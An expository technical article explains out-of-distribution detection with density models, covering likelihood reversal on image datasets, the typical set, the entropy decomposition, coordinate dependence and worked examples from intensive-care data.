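# Out-of-distribution detection with density models, and the subgroups it misses

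## What does a density model measure, and when is an input out of distribution?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. The model returns an answer for any input in the right format, but its measured accuracy holds only for inputs like those in its training and test data. An OOD detector runs alongside the model and warns users when an input looks unfamiliar, ideally before anyone acts on the answer.

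Many detectors use a density model, which assigns each input a probability density learned from the training data. They flag an input as possibly out of distribution (OOD) when the logarithm of that density, called the log-likelihood, is low. Statisticians have looked for outliers for many decades, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) remark in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that OOD detection is a surprisingly young field within deep learning. Most of its methods date from 2016 or later.

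In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained neural networks to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital, using the first 48 hours of measurements. Their main data were 21,139 stays selected from MIMIC-III, a database of admissions to a Boston hospital. They represented each stay as 588 numbers, made up of six statistics for each of 14 clinical variables, such as heart rate and blood pH, over each of seven time periods. If the hospital had been using such a network when the first COVID-19 patients arrived, the network would still have produced a risk of death for each of them, and the doctor could not have known from that number that the training data held no patient with this combination of symptoms.

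### The detection rule

The usual rule is short. Fit a density $p$ to the training records, choose a threshold $\tau$, and flag a new record $x$ if

$$\log p(x) < \tau .$$

For continuous measurements, $p(x)$ is a probability per unit of volume, so it can exceed one and its value depends on the units of the features. A log-likelihood of −40 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the values that ordinary records receive. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) traces the rule of thresholding the density to Bishop, and describes setting the threshold so that the region above it holds a fixed share of the probability, say 95%. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) expresses the same idea using the share $\alpha$ of normal data that may fall outside the region. Both versions flag the same inputs if the log-density is used instead,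 because the logarithm preserves the order of the densities.

In practice, one sets the threshold at the fifth percentile of scores for records that the model did not train on. This fixes the number of false alarms in advance. Ulmer and colleagues kept 15% of their stays, about 3,170, for testing, and a 5% threshold would flag roughly 160 of these even if none involved an unfamiliar patient.

### What each model computes

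Probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA) is the simplest density model in the medical studies. It treats a record with $d$ features as a linear mixture of a few hidden quantities $z$ plus noise, $x = Wz + \mu + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The density of $x$ is then a single Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $C = WW^\top + \sigma^2 I$, so that

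$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x-\mu)^\top C^{-1}(x-\mu) + \log\det C + d\log 2\pi\right].$$

Only the first term in the brackets depends on the patient. It is the squared distance from the average patient, with each direction scaled by the spread of the training data along it. PPCA therefore ranks patients by this distance from a single centre. Ulmer and colleagues used 15 hidden dimensions for their 588 features.

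A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the linear map with a neural network, the decoder, which turns $z$ into a distribution $p(x \mid z)$. The density of $x$ becomes an average over all possible $z$, and for a network of useful size nobody can compute that average exactly. A second network, the encoder, proposes a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over the hidden values that might have produced $x$, and training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

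$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\left[\log p(x\mid z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild $x$ from its encoding. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes encodings that stray from the distribution assumed for $z$. The bound is below the true value by the divergence between $q(z \mid x)$ and the exact posterior $p(z \mid x)$, which varies between inputs. A patient's record can therefore get a low score because the encoder fits it badly, even if its density under the model is ordinary.

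A normalizing flow needs no bound. It is an invertible network $f$ that maps $x$ to a point of the same dimension, with training arranged so that the mapped data follow a standard Gaussian $p_z$. The change-of-variables formula, which Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) set out in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, gives the exact log-likelihood under the model:

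$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right| .$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Take a single feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The map $f(x) = 10x$ turns it into a standard Gaussian, and at $x = 0$ the formula gives a log-density of −0.92 + 2.30 = 1.38, or a density of about 4. Without the second term, the formula would not account for how tightly the original values cluster. Computing the density exactly restricts the choice of network, because $f$ must have an inverse and its determinant must be easy to compute.

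The plain autoencoder often appears in the same tables. An encoder $E$ compresses the record, a decoder $D$ rebuilds it, and the reconstruction error $\|x - D(E(x))\|^2$ serves as the novelty score. This score is not a density, because a network that had learned to copy every input would have zero error everywhere, and no density can be equally high over all of space. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder does not estimate the density explicitly, though they point out that it is related to PPCA. With purely linear layers, an autoencoder finds the same main directions as principal component analysis, but a patient with extreme values along those directions would have almost no reconstruction error and a very low PPCA density.

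Labels in this literature therefore need some care. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023), a benchmark on intensive-care data, lists the autoencoder among the density-based methods. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) scores PPCA and a flow by log-likelihood but its VAE by reconstruction error, so its VAE results do not test the bound above.

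Both studies also include local outlier factor, an older method that doesn't use a neural network. It estimates the density of the data around a record and compares it with the density around the record's nearest neighbours (Zadorozhny and colleagues used five). The method does not flag a record in a sparse region if its neighbours are just as isolated, whereas a density threshold might flag all of them.

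The newest variant removes the fitting step. Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja (2026), in *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data*, pretrained one network on synthetic tables whose exact densities they knew. The frozen network takes a new table as context and returns the log-density of any further row, up to a constant that is the same for the whole table and so does not affect the ranking of rows. But the pretraining tables had between 2 and 50 features, far fewer than the 588 in the Boston data.

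### How researchers score a detector

The standard measure of detection performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution input, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Values below 0.5 mean that OOD inputs receive the higher likelihood more often than not, a failure called likelihood reversal.

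Suppose a density model gives three in-distribution patients log-likelihoods of −2, −4 and −7, and three OOD patients −3, −8 and −9. Pairing each OOD patient with each in-distribution patient gives nine pairs. The OOD patient at −3 looks more unusual than only the in-distribution patient at −2, while those at −8 and −9 look more unusual than all three. The detector therefore orders seven of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 7/9, or about 0.78.

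AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a hospital has to pick one. Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore also report the false-positive rate at 95% detection, often written FPR@95. This is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, catching 95% of three patients means catching all three, so the threshold must lie just above −3. The in-distribution patients at −4 and −7 are then flagged too, a rate of 67%. Li and colleagues use the same name for the reverse quantity, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. That puts the threshold at −7, and the only OOD patient it accepts is the one at −3, a rate of 33%. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which of the two rates each table reports.

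### Rare, foreign and mispredicted inputs

A density model measures how rare an input is under the training distribution, but people who read its warnings usually want to know whether the input came from another distribution or whether the predictor is about to make a mistake.

Rare inputs can still belong to the training distribution. For example, in the Amsterdam intensive-care data that Zadorozhny and colleagues studied, 4.9% of patients died or returned to intensive care within seven days of discharge. The prediction model is meant to identify these patients, but Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that a density model trained on few of them can flag new ones as OOD. Fitting a separate density for each outcome would not help, because one would have to know a patient's outcome to choose which density to apply.

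Foreign inputs need not be rare either. Li and colleagues consider training data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A rule that accepts the central 95% of the training distribution accepts everything between −1.96 and 1.96, and about 48% of the OOD draws land in that range. No improvement of the density model would catch them. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a given $x$ is foreign:

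$$\frac{P(\mathrm{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\mathrm{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \mathrm{OOD})}{p(x)} \cdot \frac{P(\mathrm{OOD})}{P(\mathrm{ID})},$$

where ID stands for in-distribution and $p(x)$ is the training density. The density model supplies one of these four quantities. The density of the foreign data is missing, and usually nobody has it, because nobody knows in advance which foreign data will arrive.

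A model can predict well for patients who differ clearly from its training data. Ulmer and colleagues trained a standard network to predict mortality on MIMIC-III and applied it to eICU, a database from many hospitals across the United States. Its AUROC (here the probability that a patient who died had received a higher risk than one who survived) was 0.87 on eICU and 0.85 on MIMIC-III, even though the two databases barely overlapped in a two-dimensional projection. Newborns also differed clearly from the training data, but for them every predictor did about as well as chance or worse, with AUROCs from 0.34 to 0.52. A detector that flagged both groups would have been right that they came from outside the training data, but only the flag on newborns would have helped identify poor predictions.

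Errors also occur on familiar inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) studied image classifiers, one of which misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images in its own training set. They simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every foreign image and accepts every familiar one. On tests with images of unknown classes, it caught fewer than 93% of the classifier's errors in the median case, because the rest were mistakes on ordinary test images. They conclude that researchers should judge such detectors by the errors they catch. That is good advice when labelled outcomes exist, but there are none for a disease that appeared last week, and unfamiliarity may then be the only signal available.

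Which unfamiliar inputs a detector should flag depends on its purpose. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, reports that most work in the field looks for semantic shift, meaning inputs from classes the model has never seen. A covariate shift changes the features but not the set of classes. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, give the example of an online marketplace that sorts listings into product categories. The detector should accept a new seller's listing in a known category and reject a listing in an unknown one, although both look unfamiliar. Mortality prediction has only two outcomes, so no unknown class can appear. Every new patient group is therefore a covariate shift in the broad sense used by Ulmer and colleagues, who apply the term whenever the feature distributions of the training data and new data differ.

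### How a patient group becomes OOD in an experiment

To test a detector, researchers need inputs they know are out of distribution, and they commonly get them by withholding a group from the training data. Ulmer and colleagues, with advice from medical professionals, chose groups by age, sex, ethnicity, type of admission and diagnosis. For each group, such as patients with thyroid disorders, they removed all members from the training data and trained on the remaining patients. They then scored the withheld group and computed the AUROC against in-distribution patients. They also ran a Welch's t-test, which compares two averages, on every feature and reported the percentage of features on which the group differed significantly from the rest.

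Zadorozhny and colleagues point out that medical datasets have entry criteria, and that patients who fail them can serve as OOD inputs without any retraining. Their prediction task used only each patient's last day in intensive care, so records from earlier days served as OOD groups. Another OOD group consisted of 130 patients with confirmed COVID-19.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues separate OOD data into two levels of difficulty. Near-OOD data closely resemble the training data. For example, they trained on patients over 70 and treated younger patients from the same database as OOD. Far-OOD data differ widely from the training data, as when they trained on MIMIC-IV and used eICU patients as OOD. The labels reflect how the researchers built the test, not a measured distance between the distributions.

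Withholding a group from training also changes the detector. Emergency and urgent admissions made up 87% of the MIMIC-III cohort, so a detector trained without them learns from only the remaining 13% and is unlike one a hospital would install. A more basic problem is that the experimenter decides that the withheld group counts as out of distribution. If the group's records followed the same distribution as everyone else's, any detector's expected AUROC would be 0.5, and that score would not indicate a fault in the detector.

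## Can a correct density rank other data above its own?

A density threshold catches out-of-distribution inputs only if they fall where the training density is low. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that deep density models of images failed this condition on datasets that no person would confuse. Models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, which contains house numbers from Google Street View, than to CIFAR-10 images. Choi and Jang independently reported the same reversal at about the same time.

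A likelihood reversal can occur even when the density is exactly right, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned the density badly. An example with two Gaussians is enough to show how this happens.

### House numbers under a model of photographs

The main model in the 2018 experiments was a small version of Glow, a normalizing flow for images. Nalisnick and colleagues reported likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.39 on its training photographs, 3.46 on held-out photographs and 2.39 on the house numbers. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits between the held-out photographs and the house numbers adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, or about 2,290 nats (the equivalent unit for natural logarithms).

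Glow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, averaged 2.96 bits per dimension on held-out clothing and 1.83 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which means it gave the digits the higher likelihood. Glow trained on the celebrity faces of CelebA also gave a higher likelihood to the house numbers of SVHN than to held-out faces. When trained on ImageNet, it gave higher likelihoods to SVHN by a wide margin and to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by a modest one. The likelihood histograms for the house numbers and the digits had shifted as a whole, so outliers did not cause these averages. A PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and a VAE showed the same reversal on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST.

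The effect occurs in only one direction. Glow trained on SVHN assigned lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, as hoped, and Glow trained on MNIST assigned lower likelihood to FashionMNIST than to MNIST.

Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows left the gap nearly unchanged. Stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN had higher likelihoods throughout. They also built a flow whose determinant is the same for every input, so the stretching term in the change-of-variables formula could not raise one image's likelihood above another's, and SVHN still had higher likelihoods. Under the CIFAR-10 model, a uniform grey image scored 0.589 bits per dimension, better than any of the datasets, while random noise scored 15.8.

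Newer models have not removed the problem. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) reports the same reversal on CIFAR-10 and SVHN for a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images step by step. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained continuous normalizing flows, a more flexible kind of flow, on three datasets and scored each against the other two. Their AUROCs for the plain log-likelihood were:

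| Training data | CIFAR-10 as OOD | SVHN as OOD | CelebA as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 0.105 | 0.496 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | – | 0.999 |
| CelebA | 0.728 | 0.179 | – |

Both clear reversals have SVHN as the OOD data, and they disappear when SVHN supplies the training data.

### A perfect density with the same fault

Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that the flow with the constant determinant ranks SVHN above CIFAR-10 because SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean pixel values and a smaller variance. The simplest case of this kind uses a density that is known exactly, so there is no fitting error.

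Let the training data follow $P = N(0, I)$ in $d$ dimensions, and let the OOD data follow $Q = N(0, 0.25\,I)$. Both distributions have the same centre, but $Q$ has half the standard deviation in every direction. The detector uses the true density of $P$:

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2 - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

The squared length $\|x\|^2$ averages $d$ for draws from $P$ and $d/4$ for draws from $Q$. The OOD data therefore score higher on average by

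$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(d - \tfrac{d}{4}\right) = 0.375\,d ,$$

which is 37.5 nats in 100 dimensions.

An OOD record looks more unusual than an in-distribution record only if it lies farther from the centre. In one dimension this happens with probability $1 - \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan 2 \approx 0.295$, which is the AUROC. The AUROC falls to 0.20 in two dimensions, 0.02 in ten and about $10^{-11}$ in 100. A threshold at the fifth percentile of density also misses the OOD records in 100 dimensions, because it flags only records whose squared length exceeds about 124, while the squared lengths of the OOD records average 25 with a standard deviation of 3.5.

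The example also reproduces the asymmetry. If $Q$ supplies the training data and $P$ the OOD data, the model's log-density is a constant minus $2\|x\|^2$. The OOD records then score 150 nats lower on average than records from $Q$, and the detector separates the two almost perfectly.

To apply the idea to images, Nalisnick and colleagues expanded the log-density to second order around a shared mean $x_0$. With $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$ for the two covariances, the advantage of the OOD data is approximately

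$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left[\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_Q - \Sigma_P)\right].$$

For the Gaussians, the second derivative is $-I$ and the covariances differ by $-0.75\,I$, so the formula gives exactly 37.5. For the constant-determinant flow, the sign depends only on the pixel variances. Summed over the image, the variances in the three colour channels were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The formula therefore predicts a reversal for practically any setting of that flow's parameters. It also predicts that pulling pixel values towards mid-grey should raise the likelihood, and it did for both datasets. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, since it gives the direction of the gap but not a reliable size.

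### The typical set

Records from $Q$ can have high density under $P$ even though $P$ almost never produces records like them. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 6 around the centre holds 99.7% of $Q$ and less than a billionth of $P$.

Density is probability per unit of volume, and in many dimensions there is very little volume near the centre. For a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, a thin shell at radius 10 has $2^{99}$, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$, times the volume of an equally thin shell at radius 5. Its density is lower by a factor of $e^{37.5}$, or about $2 \times 10^{16}$. The outer shell therefore holds about $3 \times 10^{13}$ times as much probability, even though every point in it is less dense.

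Information theory has a name for the region where the draws land. The typical set contains the records whose negative log-density is close to its average, the entropy $H(P)$. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, work this out for a Gaussian. For a single record from $N(0, I)$, the condition is

$$\left|-\log p(x) - H(P)\right| = \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\,d - \|x\|^2\right| \le \epsilon .$$

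With $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 20$ nats, this condition describes a shell between radius 7.7 and radius 11.8, which holds about 99.4% of the draws. The centre, where the density is highest, lies outside the shell. Records from $Q$ have a squared length near 25, or a radius near 5, so their density is far too high to meet the condition.

Nalisnick and colleagues conjectured that the image models behave in the same way. In their illustration, a Gaussian centred on the all-grey image never generates anything like that image. The FashionMNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, yet they never saw the model generate one. The CIFAR-10 model never generated anything resembling a house number. They therefore developed a test that flags unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari,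 Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports a related pattern, in which a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave notably lower likelihoods to its own samples than to OOD images.

The shell is easy to describe for a Gaussian with independent features, but real data rarely have such a simple form. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that it is hard to extend the idea to general distributions and still guarantee that draws concentrate in the region it identifies. A reversal also does not require many dimensions, although more dimensions make it more complete. In one dimension, the densest point of $P$ lies in the middle of its draws, with no empty centre, yet the AUROC is 0.295.

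### Splitting the gap into divergence and entropy

The Gaussian calculation relied on particular formulas, but the average gap has a general form for any pair of distributions. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, derive it from a standard identity. Let $p_\theta$ be the density of a model $P_\theta$, and let $q$ be the density of $Q$. Adding and subtracting $\log q$ gives

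$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log\frac{p_\theta}{q}\right] + \mathbb{E}_Q[\log q] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - H(Q).$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a minus sign. It measures how badly the model fits $Q$ and is zero only if the two agree. The second is the entropy of $Q$, which does not involve the model at all. The same identity holds for $P$, and subtracting one from the other gives the expected gap:

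$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

A detector needs this gap to be positive. Training shrinks $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$, and a foreign $Q$ usually makes $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$ large, and both effects increase the gap. But if $Q$ is much more concentrated than $P$, the difference in entropy is negative and can outweigh them.

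In the 100-dimensional example the model is perfect, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta) = 0$. The other terms are

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = 50\,(0.25 - 1 - \ln 0.25) \approx 31.8, \qquad H(Q) - H(P) = 50 \ln 0.25 \approx -69.3 .$$

The divergence and the entropy difference sum to −37.5, as before. The divergence is positive because $Q$ differs from the training distribution, but the entropy difference is negative and more than twice as large in magnitude. With the roles exchanged, the divergence is 80.7 and the entropy difference is +69.3. Both terms now favour the detector, and they sum to the 150 nats found above. The decomposition accounts for the one-way pattern in the image experiments if photographs have higher entropy than house numbers. Kim and colleagues have since extended it to tabular data.

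Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to get from a gap in average log-likelihoods to a bound on how individual pairs rank, which the gap alone does not determine. Suppose OOD inputs score higher by $\mu$ on average, and let $\sigma^2$ be the sum of the variances of the two sets of log-likelihoods. Then a random OOD input outscores an independent in-distribution input with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the example, $\sigma^2 = 50 + 3.1$ and $\mu = 37.5$, so the probability is at least 96% and the AUROC is at most 0.04. In one dimension, $\sigma^2$ exceeds $\mu^2$, so the bound is negative and uninformative.

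Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the role of entropy by raising it artificially. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA and added Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.001 to 0.02, the AUROC climbed steadily, approaching 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01. The entropy account predicts this rise, but noise also makes the SVHN images less like any photograph, which can raise the divergence term as well. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that they could not control that term, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of entropy.

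### How the choice of coordinates changes the ranking

A perfect density has another weakness, which appears even with a single distribution. In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, Le Lan and Dinh argue that whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how it was recorded. An invertible change of features loses no information, so with unlimited data and a perfect model, it should not change which records the detector flags. But a density threshold can flag different records after such a change, because the change divides each record's density by the absolute value of the map's Jacobian determinant, which can differ from one record to the next. Density rises where the map squeezes records together and falls where it spreads them apart.

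Suppose a laboratory value has a standard lognormal distribution, so its natural logarithm follows $N(0,1)$. One patient has a value of 1 and another has 0.2. Their logarithms are 0 and −1.61, with densities of 0.399 and 0.109, so the second patient looks more unusual on the log scale. Dividing each density by the patient's value gives the densities on the raw scale, 0.399/1 = 0.399 and 0.109/0.2 = 0.546. The first patient now looks more unusual, even though both densities are exactly right for the same population.

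The choice of scale also changes which patients get a warning. On the log scale, a rule that flags the least dense 5% catches values below 0.14 or above 7.1. On the raw scale, the same rule catches values below about 0.03 or above about 5.2, so it flags hardly any low ones. A patient with a dangerously low value of 0.1 would trigger a warning only on the log scale.

Linear rescaling, such as converting milligrams to grams or subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, cannot change the ranking because it multiplies every density by the same constant. The ranking can change only if the transformation stretches some regions more than others, as a logarithm does.

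For the two Gaussians, a change of coordinates reverses the ranking. If we describe each 100-dimensional record by its distance $r$ from the centre and 99 angles instead of 100 coordinates, the density gains a factor of $r^{99}$ and another factor that depends only on the angles, which have the same distribution under $P$ and $Q$. Moving from radius 5 to radius 10 now adds $99\ln 2 \approx 68.6$ nats to the log density and subtracts 37.5. Typical records from $P$ therefore score about 31 nats higher than typical records from $Q$, and the detector works. In the decomposition, changing coordinates leaves both divergences unchanged and alters only the entropies.

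Le Lan and Dinh prove that rewriting records with an invertible map can change their density ranking almost without limit. Replacing a single measurement by its percentile makes its distribution uniform, so every value has density 1 and the ranking disappears. A similar map exists for records with many features. Their first proposition shows that, for nearly any continuous positive score $s(x)$, some invertible map makes the density of the rewritten records equal to $s(x)$. The map needs to change only one feature, which it stretches at the rate $p(x)/s(x)$. Stretching divides the original density $p(x)$ by that rate, which leaves $s(x)$.

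Fixing the overall distribution in advance does not help either. In two or more dimensions, their second proposition gives a map that swaps the densities of any two chosen records without changing the distribution of the data as a whole. For example, a point at the centre of a Gaussian can swap places with one far out in the tail, and the data still follow the same Gaussian. So knowing that a flow's transformed data are Gaussian does not determine which records should count as unusual.

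Many of these maps are contrived. Building them requires knowing the true density, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design features to mislead a detector. But they also give an example with ordinary colour values, in which about one pixel in 1,000 is white and nearly all the rest are shades of black. The black pixels spread over 1,000 times as much colour space, so black and white have the same density, and a threshold would flag only a rare dark grey that is barely visible against the black. With laboratory data, choosing between raw and logarithmic values is routine, and that choice can reverse a ranking. Categorical columns do not have this problem because relabelling categories does not change their probabilities, although merging or splitting them does.

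### Is this what happened with the image models?

These arguments prove that a correct density can rank data from another distribution above its own, but not that the image models had learned a correct density or that this effect caused the CIFAR-10 result.

The two Gaussians cannot account for the size of the effect. For a Gaussian with any covariance, the log-density at the peak exceeds the average log-density by exactly half a nat per dimension, or 0.72 bits. Under Glow, the average log-density of house-number images exceeded that of held-out photographs by 1.075 bits per dimension. Glow's density therefore cannot be a single Gaussian.

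The evidence for the entropy account is also incomplete. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem infer that CIFAR-10 has higher entropy than SVHN from the fact that its images look more complex. They did not measure either entropy, because estimating entropy in thousands of dimensions is an unsolved problem. They also raise an objection to their own account. If the true distribution of photographs gave no probability to house numbers, a perfect model would give them zero density. The divergence would then be infinite, and no difference in entropy could outweigh it. Since the trained models gave house numbers high likelihoods, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem conclude that poor fit may be part of the cause. Other researchers hold that model error is the main cause.

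Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise on the images would make the two distributions overlap, so one should not assume complete separation. The overlap makes the divergence finite, but it could still be very large, and the reversal occurs only if the divergence is smaller than the difference in entropy.

A model with a small error in its fit can also assign higher density to other data than to its own, just as a perfect model can. Kamkari and colleagues describe a model in three dimensions that places nearly all its probability on a thin sheet, where the training data lie, and a small share $\delta$ on a distant thin thread. The sheet has standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and $\varepsilon$ in the third, and the thread has $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in two. The thread's centre is denser than the sheet's whenever $\varepsilon$ is smaller than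 about $\sigma\delta$. With $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, it is about twice as dense, yet only one sample in 1,000 comes from the thread. If other data lie on the thread, the model almost never generates them but gives them the highest density, which is the pattern seen with house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet conclusively explained the image results.

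More recent experiments suggest that the networks themselves contribute to the ranking. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the density that each of several networks gave them. Smooth, simple images came first and busy ones last, and for most of the networks this order agreed closely with how well each image compresses. They then retrained Glow on only the photograph to which the original model had given the lowest density. The new model's ranking of the test images still correlated with the original ranking at 0.84 to 0.89, depending on when they stopped training. For iGPT, a network that predicts images pixel by pixel, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.96. One complex photograph contains almost no information about how common simple images are, so the frequency of simple images in the training data cannot explain why the retrained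 models give them higher density.

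## What errors do learned density models add?

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute the reversals on image datasets to errors in the learned density. They start from a limit that applies to every detector, including one with a perfect density.

### No detector beats chance against every distribution

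A detector gives each record a single score, and many different records share the same score. Zhang and colleagues use this to construct an OOD distribution that the detector cannot distinguish from the training data. They keep the share of records at each score the same but change which records with that score occur. Because the scores follow the same distribution in both cases, the detector flags equal shares of both at any threshold, and its AUROC is 0.5.

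Their example is a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, where the density depends only on the distance from the centre. Flipping the sign of $x_2$ whenever a point's coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ have opposite signs empties half of the plane, but every point keeps its distance from the centre and therefore its density. Each coordinate on its own still follows a standard Gaussian, but the correlation between them rises from 0 to $2/\pi \approx 0.64$. If these were two laboratory values that varied independently in the training patients but together in a new group, the density would not reveal the change. The typicality test would also miss it, because it uses only the log-density.

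A different score, the product $x_1 x_2$, detects this group with an AUROC of 0.75, but the same construction produces other distributions that this score misses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers have to state which OOD distributions they care about before they can call one score better than another.

### The case against a correct density

Under the typical-set explanation, a correct density of photographs can be high at images of house numbers, provided that the region around them holds almost no probability. Zhang and colleagues object that the two distributions would then have to overlap, so no detector could separate them perfectly. When distributions overlap, a wrong density can detect OOD data better than the correct one. If $p$ is the density of the training data and $q$ is the density of the OOD data, a model proportional to $p(x)/q(x)$ ranks records as well as any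 score can, even though it is the wrong density for the training data.

To demonstrate this with a distribution they knew exactly, they treated a published Glow model as the true density, drew 40,000 images from it and briefly trained a smaller Glow on them. The smaller model fitted the samples worse than the true density, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but separated them from CelebA faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

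Neither consequence is a strong objection to the typical-set explanation. The two Gaussians in the previous section overlap everywhere, but a rule based on distance from the centre still separates them almost perfectly in 100 dimensions. Bayes' rule also implies that whenever the OOD density varies, the training density alone is not the best possible score.

Their objection to the typical set itself is stronger. For long strings of independent binary digits, each of which is 1 with probability 75%, the typical set contains the strings with about 75% ones. It excludes the all-ones string, even though that string is the most probable. Replacing one of the typical strings with the all-ones string keeps the set the same size and slightly increases its total probability. So the typical set's small size and high total probability can't justify treating the all-ones string as OOD.

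Zhang and colleagues find it more plausible that the image distributions do not overlap, since nobody would expect a house number to appear in even an unlimited sample from the CIFAR-10 distribution. If so, a correct density would be zero at every house number and give an AUROC of 1, whatever coordinates represent the images. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

A model can be badly wrong about such images and still generate good samples. In their illustration, the training distribution spreads its probability evenly over a million items, and the OOD distribution covers 10,000 others. Suppose a model moves 1% of the probability from the training items to the OOD items. Each OOD item has probability $10^{-6}$ and each training item $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$, so every OOD item is more likely than every training item. Yet only one sample in 100 is an OOD item, and the average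 negative log-likelihood of the training distribution rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255 nats. For comparison, the average for Glow on held-out CIFAR-10 photographs was about 7,400 nats, so an extra 0.01 would go unnoticed. The thin-thread model of Kamkari and colleagues works in the same way.

Training does not correct such errors, because maximum likelihood depends on the density only at the training records. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, conclude that the training objective has limited influence on which inputs a flow treats as OOD. They prove that for any bounded density, any finite training set and any finite set of other records, a second density exists that matches the first at every training record and is arbitrarily high at the others. They construct it by moving probability from regions away from the training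 records to regions around the others. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so which kind of solution the network reaches depends on its inductive biases, the preferences built into its architecture and training procedure.

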